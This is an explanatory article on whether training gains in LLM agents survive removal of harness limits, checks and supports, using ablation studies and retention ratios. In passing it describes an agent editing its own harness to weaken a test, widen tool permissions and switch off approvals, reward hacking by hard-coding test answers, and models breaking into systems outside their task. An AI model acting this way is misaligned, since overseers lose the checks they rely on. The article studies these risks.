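# Whether trained capability gains in AI agents persist without runtime constraints

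## Trained gains, runtime constraints and what it means for a gain to persist

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads the task, chooses an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result and chooses again. Developers train models to do this better, and they usually report the improvement as a higher score on a set of test tasks. During these tests, software around the model supplies tools, stops runs that go on too long, tests the work and blocks some dangerous actions, and sometimes a person reviews the result. This support and oversight takes time and money, and part of the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to watch it, so people are tempted to reduce both once the scores look good. It is hard to tell from the score how much of the improvement would then remain, because the score combines what the model learned with what its surroundings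 contribute. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from small models with public weights working on controlled tasks.

### How an agent works and what training changes

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) explains that turning a model into an agent requires at least a loop. The model receives a prompt and names an action, software executes the action, and the result goes into the next prompt. The software that runs this loop is the harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines the harness as three procedures. One builds the text the model sees at each step, another executes the model's action and updates the task record, and a third determines when the run ends.

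The model contributes the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on the text the model is given. Training usually changes the policy and leaves the harness alone. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations of good work and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the outcomes, and training makes the sequences of actions that scored well more likely. This requires no demonstrations, so an agent can learn methods that its developers never showed it, including some they don't want.

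A common algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It trains the model on differences in reward among several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a task eight times, succeeding twice for a reward of 1 and failing six times for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, so training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. (The original version also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives about +1.7 and −0.6.) If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, as Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*.

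These attempts take place inside a harness, and the reward depends on the combined performance of the model and the harness. If the harness repairs a mangled file edit, the attempt can still receive full reward, so training does little to stop the model from mangling edits. The problem will not affect the score until someone removes the repair step.

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. It is the simplest case of a measure used in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where Chen and colleagues (2021) generated n programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and estimated the chance that at least one of k programs would pass. When k = 1, the estimate is c/n. Because agents behave differently from run to run, careful evaluators repeat the test. Tang and colleagues, for example, average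 the results of three runs, with one attempt per task in each. An agent with a respectable pass@1 can still need checking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### Limits, checks, corrections and supports

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and group them by whether they determine what the agent can do, determine what it may do, or check and sustain its behaviour. A slightly different grouping is more useful for asking what happens when a component is removed. The examples below come from the web research agent they use as an illustration.

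| Kind | What it does | In a web research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Rules out actions or ends the run | The user must approve every sign-in and upload; the run stops at a time limit |
| Check | Tests or reviews the work | Software checks that the cited pages support the final claims |
| Correction | Puts a run back on course with a reset, a retry or a reminder | Software retries a failed page request, or resumes the run from saved notes |
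| Harness support | Makes the task easier | A tool extracts text from PDFs; instructions recommend primary sources |

Limits, checks and corrections are all runtime constraints because they act from outside the model to restrain, test or repair what it does while it works. Human review counts as a check. Harness supports are a separate category because they help the agent without restricting it.

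These categories can overlap. An automatic test that only blocks bad submissions is a check, but if the error message goes back to the model, the test is also quite a strong support. Written instructions are easy to misclassify too. A prompt instruction not to upload files looks like a limit, but the model may not follow it, whereas a permission rule in the software applies whatever the model outputs.

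Some parts of a harness seem to matter more than others. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of the harness around two small models. Removing tools or a file of accumulated lessons caused the largest losses, while removing the parts that enforce rules mostly made no difference beyond noise. The exception was a gate on when the model could finish. Without it, the smaller model delivered a result on 73% of fresh tasks, down from 88%. Some constraints are also no longer useful with newer models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness with context resets, which its engineers had added because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets did not help it.

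Many experiments remove several kinds at once. Tang and colleagues remove "tools and hooks" as one package, which includes editing tools, limits on output, automatic tests and reminders, and so covers all four rows of the table. A drop in performance after such a removal is real, but it doesn't show whether losing the help or losing the supervision caused it.

The obvious remedy is to remove one part at a time, as Wang and colleagues do for three harness mechanisms, but the losses from single removals do not add up to the loss from removing everything. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports that a custom harness raised a small model's success on software security tasks by 36.1 percentage points. Restoring the original instructions lowered success by 35.5 points, and removing all three of the new tools lowered it by 30.4. Together these losses far exceed the whole gain because the parts depend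 on one another. An instruction to finish only after a tool confirms the fix, for example, is of little use to an agent that cannot reliably view and edit the code. There is therefore no fair way to divide the total loss among the parts, and an experimenter who wants to know how the agent performs without constraints has to remove them all at once.

### The trained gain and the retention ratio

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness it runs in. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. If a trained model's score falls when the harness changes, the gain from training may still persist, because the untrained model's score might have fallen just as far. Checking this requires testing the untrained model in both harnesses too.

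Write S_trained(h, t) for the trained agent's score under harness h after it has been running for time t, and S_base(h, t) for the score of the same model before the training in question, on the same tasks. The trained gain is

G(h, t) = S_trained(h, t) − S_base(h, t)

and the retention ratio is the gain after a change divided by the gain before it:

retention ratio = G(after) / G(before)

*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes success as a function of weights and harness in much the same way, and *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports gains as the trained score minus the base score. A "base" or "untrained" model is rarely a raw model. Xi and colleagues start from one that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, so the gain includes only the effect of later training.

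Some invented numbers show how far the score and the gain can diverge. Each row after the first is the full harness with one change.

| Harness | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 40 | 60 | 20 | |
| Without the file-search tool | 25 | 45 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Without automatic tests | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Without hints | 20 | 55 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Without the cap on steps | 60 | 65 | 5 | 0.25 |

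Removing the search tool lowers the trained agent's score the most, by 15 points, but its gain over the untrained model stays the same because both models needed the tool equally. Removing the tests lowers the score by less but halves the gain, which suggests that training taught the model to rely on them. Removing the hints increases the gain, because the trained model has learned the information in them and the untrained model has not.

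The last row is unusual because the trained agent does better than before even though most of its gain has gone. This could happen if training had mainly taught the agent to finish quickly. Xi and colleagues saw training on the easier tasks in one simulated environment cut a small model's average run from 10.8 turns to 4.2. That kind of speed leads to more successes under a tight cap, but a slower model can catch up once the cap is removed. The lost gain may not matter to someone choosing an agent to deploy, because 65 is better than 60, but it should matter a good deal to someone deciding whether the training was worthwhile.

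The ratio is noisy. With 200 tasks and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and each gain has one of about 5 if the runs are independent. If the measured gain falls from 20 points to 10, the ratio is 0.5 with a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the true loss could be almost none or almost all of the gain. More tasks and repeated attempts reduce this noise. When the original gain is only two or three points, the ratio means very little, and it is better to report the gains themselves.

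Floor and ceiling effects also distort the ratio. If a coding agent loses its file editor, both models may score zero, which makes the ratio zero even though the trained model has kept what it learned. Removing a constraint can also affect behaviour other than task success, which neither S nor G measures. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which OpenAI found that a production harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to break into computers outside their task by a factor of more than 100, compared with a research set-up.

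### Three questions about persistence

To test whether a gain persists when a constraint is removed, researchers change h and keep t fixed. They need scores for both the trained and untrained models, each with and without the constraint. Researchers often skip the untrained model after the change, so they measure the drop in the trained model's score rather than the drop in the gain from training. This omission is serious because a change of harness may not move the two models' scores in the same direction. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) cites earlier work in which one interface change raised a model's accuracy and lowered that of a fine-tuned model.

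Measuring what is lost as running time grows means holding h fixed and increasing t, from a few steps to hundreds, or from minutes to days. A short test cannot measure this loss, and it can also be misleading about constraints. If a harness resets the agent's context every 200 steps, removing the reset cannot affect a run of 50 steps. Wang and colleagues make the same point about automatic summaries, which start only once the agent's history is long enough, and conclude that a mechanism has to be tested where it operates.

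A trained gain may be lost when the world or the agent changes. Websites get new layouts, companies replace their software, and users bring tasks that differ from those in the training set. The agent may also change if its developers keep training it or it rewrites its own memory and tools. In that case, S_trained after the change strictly speaking describes a different agent, and the comparison has to include tasks that the old agent could do.

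Real deployments mix the three. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, an agent that can edit its own harness might first alter a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then give a new tool permission to write files, then switch off the approval step for that tool. By the end, the agent has changed, time has passed and the constraints are gone, without anyone deciding to remove them.

### Drift, reward hacking and distribution shift

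Researchers mostly propose three causes for a gain that does not last. One is drift, the gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from its instructions or from how it behaved earlier. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose financial analyses shift from language about risks to language about opportunities, although nobody asked for a change of tone. Each report looks fine next to the one before. Drift happens partly because the agent's earlier output stays in the text it reads, so a small departure can become the precedent for the next.

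Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent might write a program that returns the expected answers to the known tests and works for nothing else. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at the scoring itself, as distinct from the broader habit of following the letter of an instruction and missing its point. Unlike drift, reward hacking doesn't require anything to decay. Part of G was never an improvement, and that part disappears under a better test. If the same faulty test supplies the scores before and after, the retention ratio can be near 1 even though the gain is worthless.

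Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. For example, a booking agent that has learned one airline's forms might face a redesigned site. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists subtler shifts, such as a tool that keeps its name but now does something different. The paper also argues that shift affects agents more than a program that labels photographs one by one, because an odd result at one step enters the agent's history and influences every later choice, and errors compound.

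Trained gains can shrink greatly under distribution shift. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping site, it gained 57.9 points there but an average of only 4.75 points in four other environments, a retention ratio of about 0.08. Changing the harness can also cause a distribution shift, because the policy learned from the inputs the old harness provided. A trained agent may therefore do worse without a constraint merely because the setup is unfamiliar, in which case some further training without the constraint might restore the lost performance.

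## Testing a trained agent with its training supports removed

The most direct way to find out whether a trained gain depends on a component of the harness is to switch that component off without changing the model's weights. This on/off test scores the trained and untrained models, each with the component on and off, using the same tasks, step limit, number of attempts and scoring program. The retention ratio is G(off) / G(on), the gain with the component off divided by the gain with it on.

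The four scores also show how training changed the model's need for the component. If a component's benefit to a model is the model's score with it on minus its score with it off, then

benefit to trained model − benefit to untrained model = G(on) − G(off)

If the result is positive, training has made the component more helpful to the model, so removing it loses part of the gain. If the result is negative, the component helps the model less after training than before, and the retention ratio is above 1.

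When the component was a support used during training, a fifth score from a control model trained without it is useful. Otherwise, an experimenter can show that the gain lasts but not that the support contributed to it.

### What a missing score hides

Evaluators can overestimate the gain from training if they don't test the untrained model with the component on. For example, a team might train a model, improve the harness during the same project, and compare the finished agent with the original model in the original harness. The difference in scores includes any effect the new harness would have had on the untrained model, but the team could easily credit all of it to training.

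Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that this kind of mistake is widespread. Their "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that for models of similar ability on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects scores more than the choice of model. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a set of long software tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A developer who trained a model slightly and changed its harness at the same time could report a gain of about ten points that came almost entirely from the harness.

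One study ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks. The plainest harness had no retries or checks, and the fullest added context compression, retries, self-checks and rollback to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within one harness. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

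That ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the experimenters tested. They chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and harnesses that differed greatly. They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons, but every reversal involves a gap of 2.5 points or less, which is five attempts out of 200. On medical tasks, Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses and found that the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for only about a quarter of the variance. The model and differences between repeated runs accounted for the rest.

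Still, the thesis applies fairly well to the on/off test. A model and its trained version often score only a few points apart, as did the models Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared, so changing the harness can easily affect the score more than training does. Their minimal design runs two models in two harnesses and keeps everything else constant. If one model is the trained version of the other, that design is the on/off test.

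A harness can help some models much more than others, so assuming equal benefit is a poor way to fill in a missing score. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Moving from the OpenCode harness to Goose raised GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score from 71.0 to 71.5 but cut Qwen3.8-27B's from 65.1 to 25.9. GLM-5.3, which did about as well as most of the others on average, fully completed 13.5 percentage points more of the tasks under OpenCode than under Codex. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences mean little, but a 39-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Stronger models' mean scores also varied less between harnesses, so a component that barely affects a trained model may matter a great deal to the weaker model it was trained from.

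### Tools the trained model still needs

HarnessAdapt-RL, the method in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (October 2026), trains a model and builds its harness at the same time, so it is a natural case for the test. Tang and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, in a minimal harness that offers only a command line. The model practised on 1,058 software repair tasks with GRPO. Meanwhile a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read records of the attempts, looked for recurring problems and wrote new tools and hooks. (A hook is a piece of software that sends the model a message when a particular event occurs, such as a failed test.)

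Tang and colleagues tested each proposed change on 46 tasks and kept it only if it raised the success rate or the share of attempts GRPO could learn from, without lowering either. They accepted six of nine proposals and ended up with eight tools and five hooks.

Some of these additions did work that the model was doing much less often. In a variant that kept the same harness for the second pass through the training tasks, the average number of tests the model ran per attempt fell from 2.83 early in the first pass to 1.21 early in the second, even though hooks reminded it to test. In response, GPT-5.6 Sol made the tool that prepares the finished patch run related tests automatically.

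Tang and colleagues then froze the trained weights and ran the model with and without the evolved tools and hooks. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, three benchmarks built from real software repairs.

| Pass@1 (%) | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Untrained, evolved harness | no score | no score | no score |
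| Trained, minimal harness | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| Trained, evolved harness | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| Apparent retention | 69% | 57% | 41% |

Removing the tools and hooks lowered the trained model's scores by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for all three losses exclude zero. On Verified, the trained model's lead over the untrained model falls from 15.4 points with the new tools to 10.6 points without them, so it keeps 69% of its lead.

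These percentages are not true retention ratios, because the second row of the table is empty. They show how much of the combined improvement, from training and tools together, survives when the tools go. If the evolved harness would have added x points to the untrained model's score on Verified, the real ratio is

10.6 / (15.4 − x)

If the tools don't affect the untrained model's score, 69% of the trained gain persists without them. If they raise its score by 4.8 points, as they do for the trained model, the whole gain persists. If they confuse the untrained model and lower its score by 2 points, 61% persists.

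Two results suggest that x is above zero. First, Tang and colleagues trained another copy of the model entirely in the minimal harness, then gave it the evolved tools, which it had never used. Its scores rose by 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points. If the untrained model would gain the same amounts, the retention ratios are about 79%, 81% and 57%. Second, the first set of new tools, tested before the model's first training update, raised the success rate on the trial tasks by a relative 13.7%. The true ratios are therefore probably higher than those in the table, but only a run of the untrained model in the evolved harness could confirm this.

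Comparing the main model with the copy trained in the minimal harness also shows that training with the evolving tools added little to what the model can do without them. The copy had the same kind of written hints during training as the main model, but none of the new tools. With the tools off for both, the main model scores 0.7 points higher across the three benchmarks combined (confidence interval −0.9 to 2.3). With the tools on for both, it scores 3.3 points higher, so training with the tools mostly taught the model to use them.

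This is slightly surprising, because the tools only package operations, including running tests, that the model could already carry out from the command line. It could in principle have learned to do the same work without them, but apparently it did not. However, each version was trained only once, and the confidence intervals cover variation among tasks, not among training runs.

### Hints that leave a lasting gain and hints that don't

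The gains from hints persisted much better than the gains from tools. During training, another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared two of the agent's attempts at a task and wrote advice for later attempts. Tang and colleagues tried several kinds of advice. "Near-answers" named the file, function and variables involved and described the exact edit. "Mechanism-level" hints explained in about 100 words when and why a repair strategy applies, without file names or code. Another kind was a shared list of up to ten general procedures.

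All the models below worked in the minimal harness, and none had hints during the test.

| Training | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| GRPO, no hints | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| GRPO, near-answers | 45.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| GRPO, general procedures | 48.2 | 20.3 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, explanations of a strategy | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 38.3 |

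Near-answers substantially raised success during training, but the model trained on them scored lower than the plain GRPO model on every benchmark, and slightly lower than the untrained model on Pro. Compared with the GRPO model across all tasks combined, the model trained on near-answers scored 2.6 points lower and the model trained on explanations scored 2.8 points higher. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. The GRPO model had twice as many training attempts per task, so the gain from explanations did not come from more practice.

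Part of the problem is that near-answers made some tasks too easy for GRPO, which provides no learning signal when every attempt at a task succeeds. All four attempts succeeded on 27.5% of task visits with near-answers, compared with 13.8% with explanations.

The other problem is that near-answers gave the model less practice at finding faulty code and working out a repair. An agent that already knows which line to change can skip both steps, but at test time the model had to do the whole job. Attempts with near-answers were 40.8% shorter than under plain GRPO, while those with explanations were only 14.5% shorter.

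Explanations did not help when Tang and colleagues supplied them only for tasks on which every earlier attempt had failed. The model reached 47.2% on Verified, about the same as with plain GRPO. This could be because the model received fewer explanations or because GLM-5.3-Flash had only failed attempts to base them on, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Moving a reasoning procedure into the weights

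Some training methods are designed to make the harness unnecessary. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes one called on-policy harness self-distillation (OPHSD). For each training question, the model writes an answer without help, and the harness produces extra material, such as a plan or a set of similar past cases. A frozen copy of the original model reads this material, then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at each point in the unaided answer. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy, so the model gradually learns to answer as if it had the extra material.

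They tested this on Qwen3-8B with two harnesses. The classification harness retrieves five similar past cases and has the model draft a label. It then retrieves five cases that share the draft label and five that don't, and asks the model to choose the final label. The two classification tasks were predicting the criminal charge from a case description and identifying the type of a chemical reaction. The charge scores below are F1, which penalises both missed and wrong charges.

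| | Criminal charges (F1, %) | Chemical reactions (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, harness off | 55.29 | 30.07 |
| Untrained, harness on | 60.22 | 79.02 |
| GRPO, harness off | 62.44 | 90.01 |
| OPHSD, harness off | 69.51 | 90.81 |
| OPHSD, harness on | 68.41 | 83.62 |

On the criminal charges task, training raised the score by 8.2 points with the harness on and 14.2 with it off, a retention ratio of 1.7. On the chemical reactions task, the gains were 4.6 and 60.7 points, a ratio of about 13. The second ratio is so large because the harness had already raised the untrained model's score to 79%, which left little for training to add with the harness on. Restoring the harness after training lowered the model's score on both tasks.

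On chemistry, the GRPO control, which used ordinary training with no harness, reached 90.0%, so nearly all of the 60.7-point gain was available without OPHSD. On criminal charges, OPHSD scored 7.1 points higher than GRPO, which is better evidence that the harness had a lasting effect. Zhao and colleagues report the best score each method reached at any point in training, which tends to inflate all the scores and makes a difference as small as 0.8 points unreliable.

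They also trained the model with a harness for competition mathematics, in which one model call writes a plan and another carries it out. The trained model solved an average of 69.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts without the harness and 69.1% with it, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The untrained model's scores are for a single attempt, so they can't be used to compute a trained gain or a retention ratio.

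The model does seem to have retained part of the procedure in its weights. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o read samples of 40 answers written without the harness and note whether each cited a specific past case. On criminal charges, the rate rose from 7.5% early in training to 97.5% late, while for GRPO it never exceeded 6.3%. This is also a little worrying, because the model still cites precedents when it has no case files to consult, and a reader could easily mistake an invented precedent for a real one.

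One of their examples suggests that restoring the harness can do harm because the retrieved cases can narrow a comparison the model already makes without them. A man with heart disease died after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model considered and listed both that charge and intentional injury. With the harness on, all five retrieved cases were fights that had led to convictions for intentional injury, and the model dropped the correct charge.

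Zhao and colleagues say that a model trained with OPHSD can learn to plan, compare cases or check its own work, because these are ways of handling information it already has. The training cannot replace live access to the outside world, such as a web search for current events or the output of a program the model has not run. The model might learn when to search and how to phrase the query, but they did not test this. They also warn that a model that no longer needs its harness may run without the harness's safeguards, and they recommend keeping human review where the stakes are high.

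### Learning from other harnesses

OPHSD works on questions with a single answer. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that act over many steps. They first built variants of a base harness, each designed to fix a particular kind of failure. During training, the agent attempts each task eight times in the base harness. If every attempt fails, a router that combines votes from several language models chooses eight variants, and the agent tries the task once in each. GRPO then trains the agent on these attempts instead of the original eight.

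The table gives average success over three attempts for a 4-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications. The router chooses one harness for each task before the attempts begin.

| | Base harness | Harness chosen by router | Benefit of router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.93 | 45.42 | 13.49 |
| Trained | 56.87 | 61.45 | 4.58 |
| Trained gain | 24.94 | 16.03 | |

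The retention ratio is about 1.6, and the router's benefit falls by two thirds. If a task counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeds, the benefit falls from 14.21 points to 0.76. The trained model has learned much of what the variants used to provide, although the variants still make it more consistent.

The router updates its choices as the model learns, so the comparison is not quite a clean on/off test. The router chose the base harness for 1.5% of tasks before training and 22.5% afterwards, and on those tasks there is nothing to switch off. Assuming its benefit on those tasks is zero, its average benefit on the remaining tasks still fell from about 13.7 points to 5.9, so the change in its choices explains only a small part of the result.

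Zhang, Jiao and colleagues controlled for the extra attempts. Plain GRPO reached 48.98% in the base harness. GRPO with additional attempts in the same harness whenever the first ones failed reached 51.91%, and Harness-S reached 56.87%. More practice therefore accounts for about 3 points of the improvement over plain GRPO, and practice in different harnesses for about 5. Harness-S beat this control by 5 to 7.5 points on all three benchmarks, for both the 4-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model. Mixing harnesses on every task, whether or not the agent needed help, did worse than plain GRPO on AppWorld.

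The trained model also worked differently in the base harness. It looked up how an application's commands work before first using them in 67.6% of AppWorld runs, compared with 38.2% after GRPO and 22.9% before training. In one case, the agent reset a password for a payment service during training with the help of a variant, and later used the same procedure for a shopping account in the base harness. The trained model still scored lower in harnesses with a different interface.

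### Why a model may not learn what its support does

Under OPHSD, the model always writes its own answers without the harness, and under Harness-S it always tries the base harness first. In HarnessAdapt-RL, each accepted tool stayed available for the rest of training, so the model had little reason to learn to manage without it. Gains may last because the model practices without the support, but such practice is not enough by itself. The near-answer hints left the model worse off even though they were absent for about half the tasks in the second pass. The studies also differ in models, tasks and kinds of support, so the comparison is only suggestive.

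Older work on reinforcement learning in games shows more exactly how a support can prevent learning. Many game-playing agents train with an action mask, a program that sets the probability of every invalid action to zero. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example in which an agent picks one of four equally likely actions and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, training raises the score of the chosen action in proportion to 0.75 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.25. If a mask blocks one of the others, the proportional changes are +0.67 for the chosen action, −0.33 for each of the two that remain, and zero for the blocked one. The agent therefore gets no direct signal to avoid the blocked action, however long it trains.

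They then removed the mask from trained agents in a simple strategy game about harvesting resources. With the mask, the agents scored 40 on every map. Without it, they scored 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest, where they tried at least 150 times, in games of at most 200 steps, to command a unit that wasn't there. On all but the smallest map, they still did better than agents trained without a mask, which scored 1 or less with or without a penalty for invalid actions.

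*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more complete loss of performance without the mask. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 possible actions, the best-performing type of network scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. The same type of network trained without a mask scored 43.9. Huang and Ontañón may have found a smaller loss because they masked only the choice of units, so their agents still encountered other invalid actions during training and could learn from them.

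A safety shield is like a mask, but it blocks dangerous actions. The Craftax masks also blocked some dangerous actions, such as walking into lava, because Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is both possible and safe. An agent that trains behind a shield may likewise never learn to avoid the actions it blocks.

To fix this, they kept the mask during training but also trained the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. At test time the network's predictions replaced the mask, and the agent scored 43.2. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game score but may not be for a shield, where one wrong prediction about a dangerous action could matter more than all the correct ones.

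## Finding out why a trained agent fails under a changed runtime

The on/off test measures how much of a trained gain survives a change to the harness, but it doesn't explain the loss. An agent might be calling a tool by its old name, redoing work that the software has discarded, or choosing badly among actions that all work. These problems can produce the same score but need different remedies. Many are cases of distribution shift at the interface, where the task is the same as in training but the harness presents it or handles the agent's actions differently.

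### Ceiling and mismatch

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* separates what a harness makes possible from what a particular model achieves in it. The ceiling is the best result that any policy could get in the harness. The mismatch is the amount a given model loses because its choices differ from the best ones. The result the model gets is called its return, so

return = ceiling − mismatch

In this study, completing a task earns a reward of 1, which shrinks by 5% with each decision. The study also penalizes the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the untrained model, as developers often do in reinforcement learning to stop training from changing a model too much. The ceiling includes the same penalty, so it isn't simply the highest possible success rate.

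The mismatch can be calculated from the model's decisions:

mismatch = τ / (1 − γ) × average KL divergence of the model's policy from the best policy

KL divergence is zero when two policies assign the same probabilities to every action, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. The average covers the situations the model itself reaches, with earlier ones counting for more, so errors in situations it reaches often count the most. The penalty strength τ is 0.1 and the discount γ is 0.95, which makes the factor in front 2.

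Training in a fixed harness can reduce the mismatch but cannot move the ceiling. If the scores are returns, the ceiling cancels out of the trained gain:

G = mismatch of untrained model − mismatch of trained model

A change of harness therefore shrinks the gain only when it adds more mismatch to the trained model than to the untrained one.

### The same information in a different order

To see where extra mismatch comes from, we can treat a policy as a set of scores, one for each action, with higher-scoring actions more probable. The model's score error is the difference between its scores and those of the best policy for the harness.

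When a model moves to a new harness, the best scores may change, perhaps because a new action is available or an old one now does something else. This is the target shift. The training residual is the error that was still there when training ended in the old harness. Readout drift is a change in the model's own scores, which occurs when the same weights respond differently to a new presentation of the same situation. Writing 1 for the old harness and 2 for the new one,

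score error in 2 = (best₁ − best₂) + (model₁ − best₁) + (model₂ − model₁)

The brackets are, in order, the target shift, the training residual and the readout drift. Each can be positive or negative for a given action, so they can partly cancel each other out.

The researchers measured readout drift on its own, using the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B and three kinds of small web task from the MiniWoB++ benchmark. The model had to tick the right checkboxes or click numbered tiles in order. These tasks have so few possible situations that the researchers could compute the best policy exactly. After training, they changed how the harness presented each situation, but not the information it contained or the effect of any action. The target shift was therefore zero, and the training residual stayed the same.

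| Presentation | Situations where the top choice changed | Mismatch | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.015 | 0.423 | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 0.484 | −0.046 | 19.2% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 0.415 | 86.0% |
| Letters for actions shifted by one | 27.7% | 0.148 | 0.289 | 57.1% |

The fields are the parts of the model's input, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. Reversing their order left the ceiling at about 0.438, which is the sum of the mismatch and the return in either row. The whole loss came from mismatch, and success fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. (The return can be negative because of the penalty.)

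Most programmers would consider reversing the fields harmless. But the model was small and had practised with only one layout, so a larger model trained on several layouts might be much less brittle. The researchers don't report how well the untrained model copes with the reversed fields, so the experiment shows a collapse in the trained model's score but doesn't give a retention ratio.

### Why a worse harness can become the better one

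A trained agent can do badly in a new harness even if further training there would make it do better than before. In an example adapted from the study, an agent chooses between two buttons, the first giving a reward of 1 and the second nothing. With a penalty strength of 0.5, a fully trained agent presses the first button 88% of the time. A new harness then reduces the first button's reward to 0 and raises the second's to 2. An agent trained in this harness could do better than before, but the old agent still presses the first button 88% of the time, so its average reward falls from 0.88 to 0.24. The second button's reward would have to exceed 7.4 for the old agent's average reward to rise.

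Something similar happened on the web tasks when the researchers let the model make two clicks in one decision. The ceiling rose by 0.012, but the trained model's mismatch rose by 0.123, so its success rate fell. The researchers then continued training one copy of the model in each harness for the same number of updates.

| Success (%) | One click per decision | Two clicks allowed |
|---|---|---|
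| Before further training | 85.1 | 72.9 |
| After further training with one click | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| After further training with two clicks | 78.3 | 88.2 |

The model that practised with two clicks ended up 3.1 points above the original agent. The copy that continued with one click didn't improve, so extra training alone cannot explain the gain. In general, the retrained agent has the higher return once

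remaining mismatch < rise in ceiling + original agent's mismatch in the old harness

Here the right-hand side is 0.012 + 0.015 = 0.027, and training brought the mismatch down from 0.137 to 0.019.

The researchers tried this with six harnesses, some of which added automatic checks, verification tools or extra instructions. Of the 30 possible moves from one harness to another, 22 initially lowered the trained model's return. In 13 of these, the new ceiling was no higher than the return the agent already had, so further training could not make the move worthwhile. They retrained the model for the other nine. All seven moves that raised the ceiling ended with a higher return than the original agent's, although in one case the success rate fell by half a point. The two that lowered the ceiling produced no gain. The size of the initial loss did not predict the outcome well, with a rank correlation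 of 0.17 across the eight moves whose results the researchers had predicted in advance.

An on/off test is therefore fairer if it also briefly retrains the agent without the component and trains a control for just as long with the component.

This is less encouraging for removing help than for adding it. The 13 hopeless moves include all five that took away the extra instructions. However, the instructions didn't affect which clicks were available, so a model could still complete the tasks without them. The ceiling fell because the untrained model behaves worse without instructions, so correcting its behaviour requires a larger change from the untrained model, which incurs a larger penalty. A developer who cares only about success and will let the model change more might do better than the ceiling suggests.

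### When saved work disappears between turns

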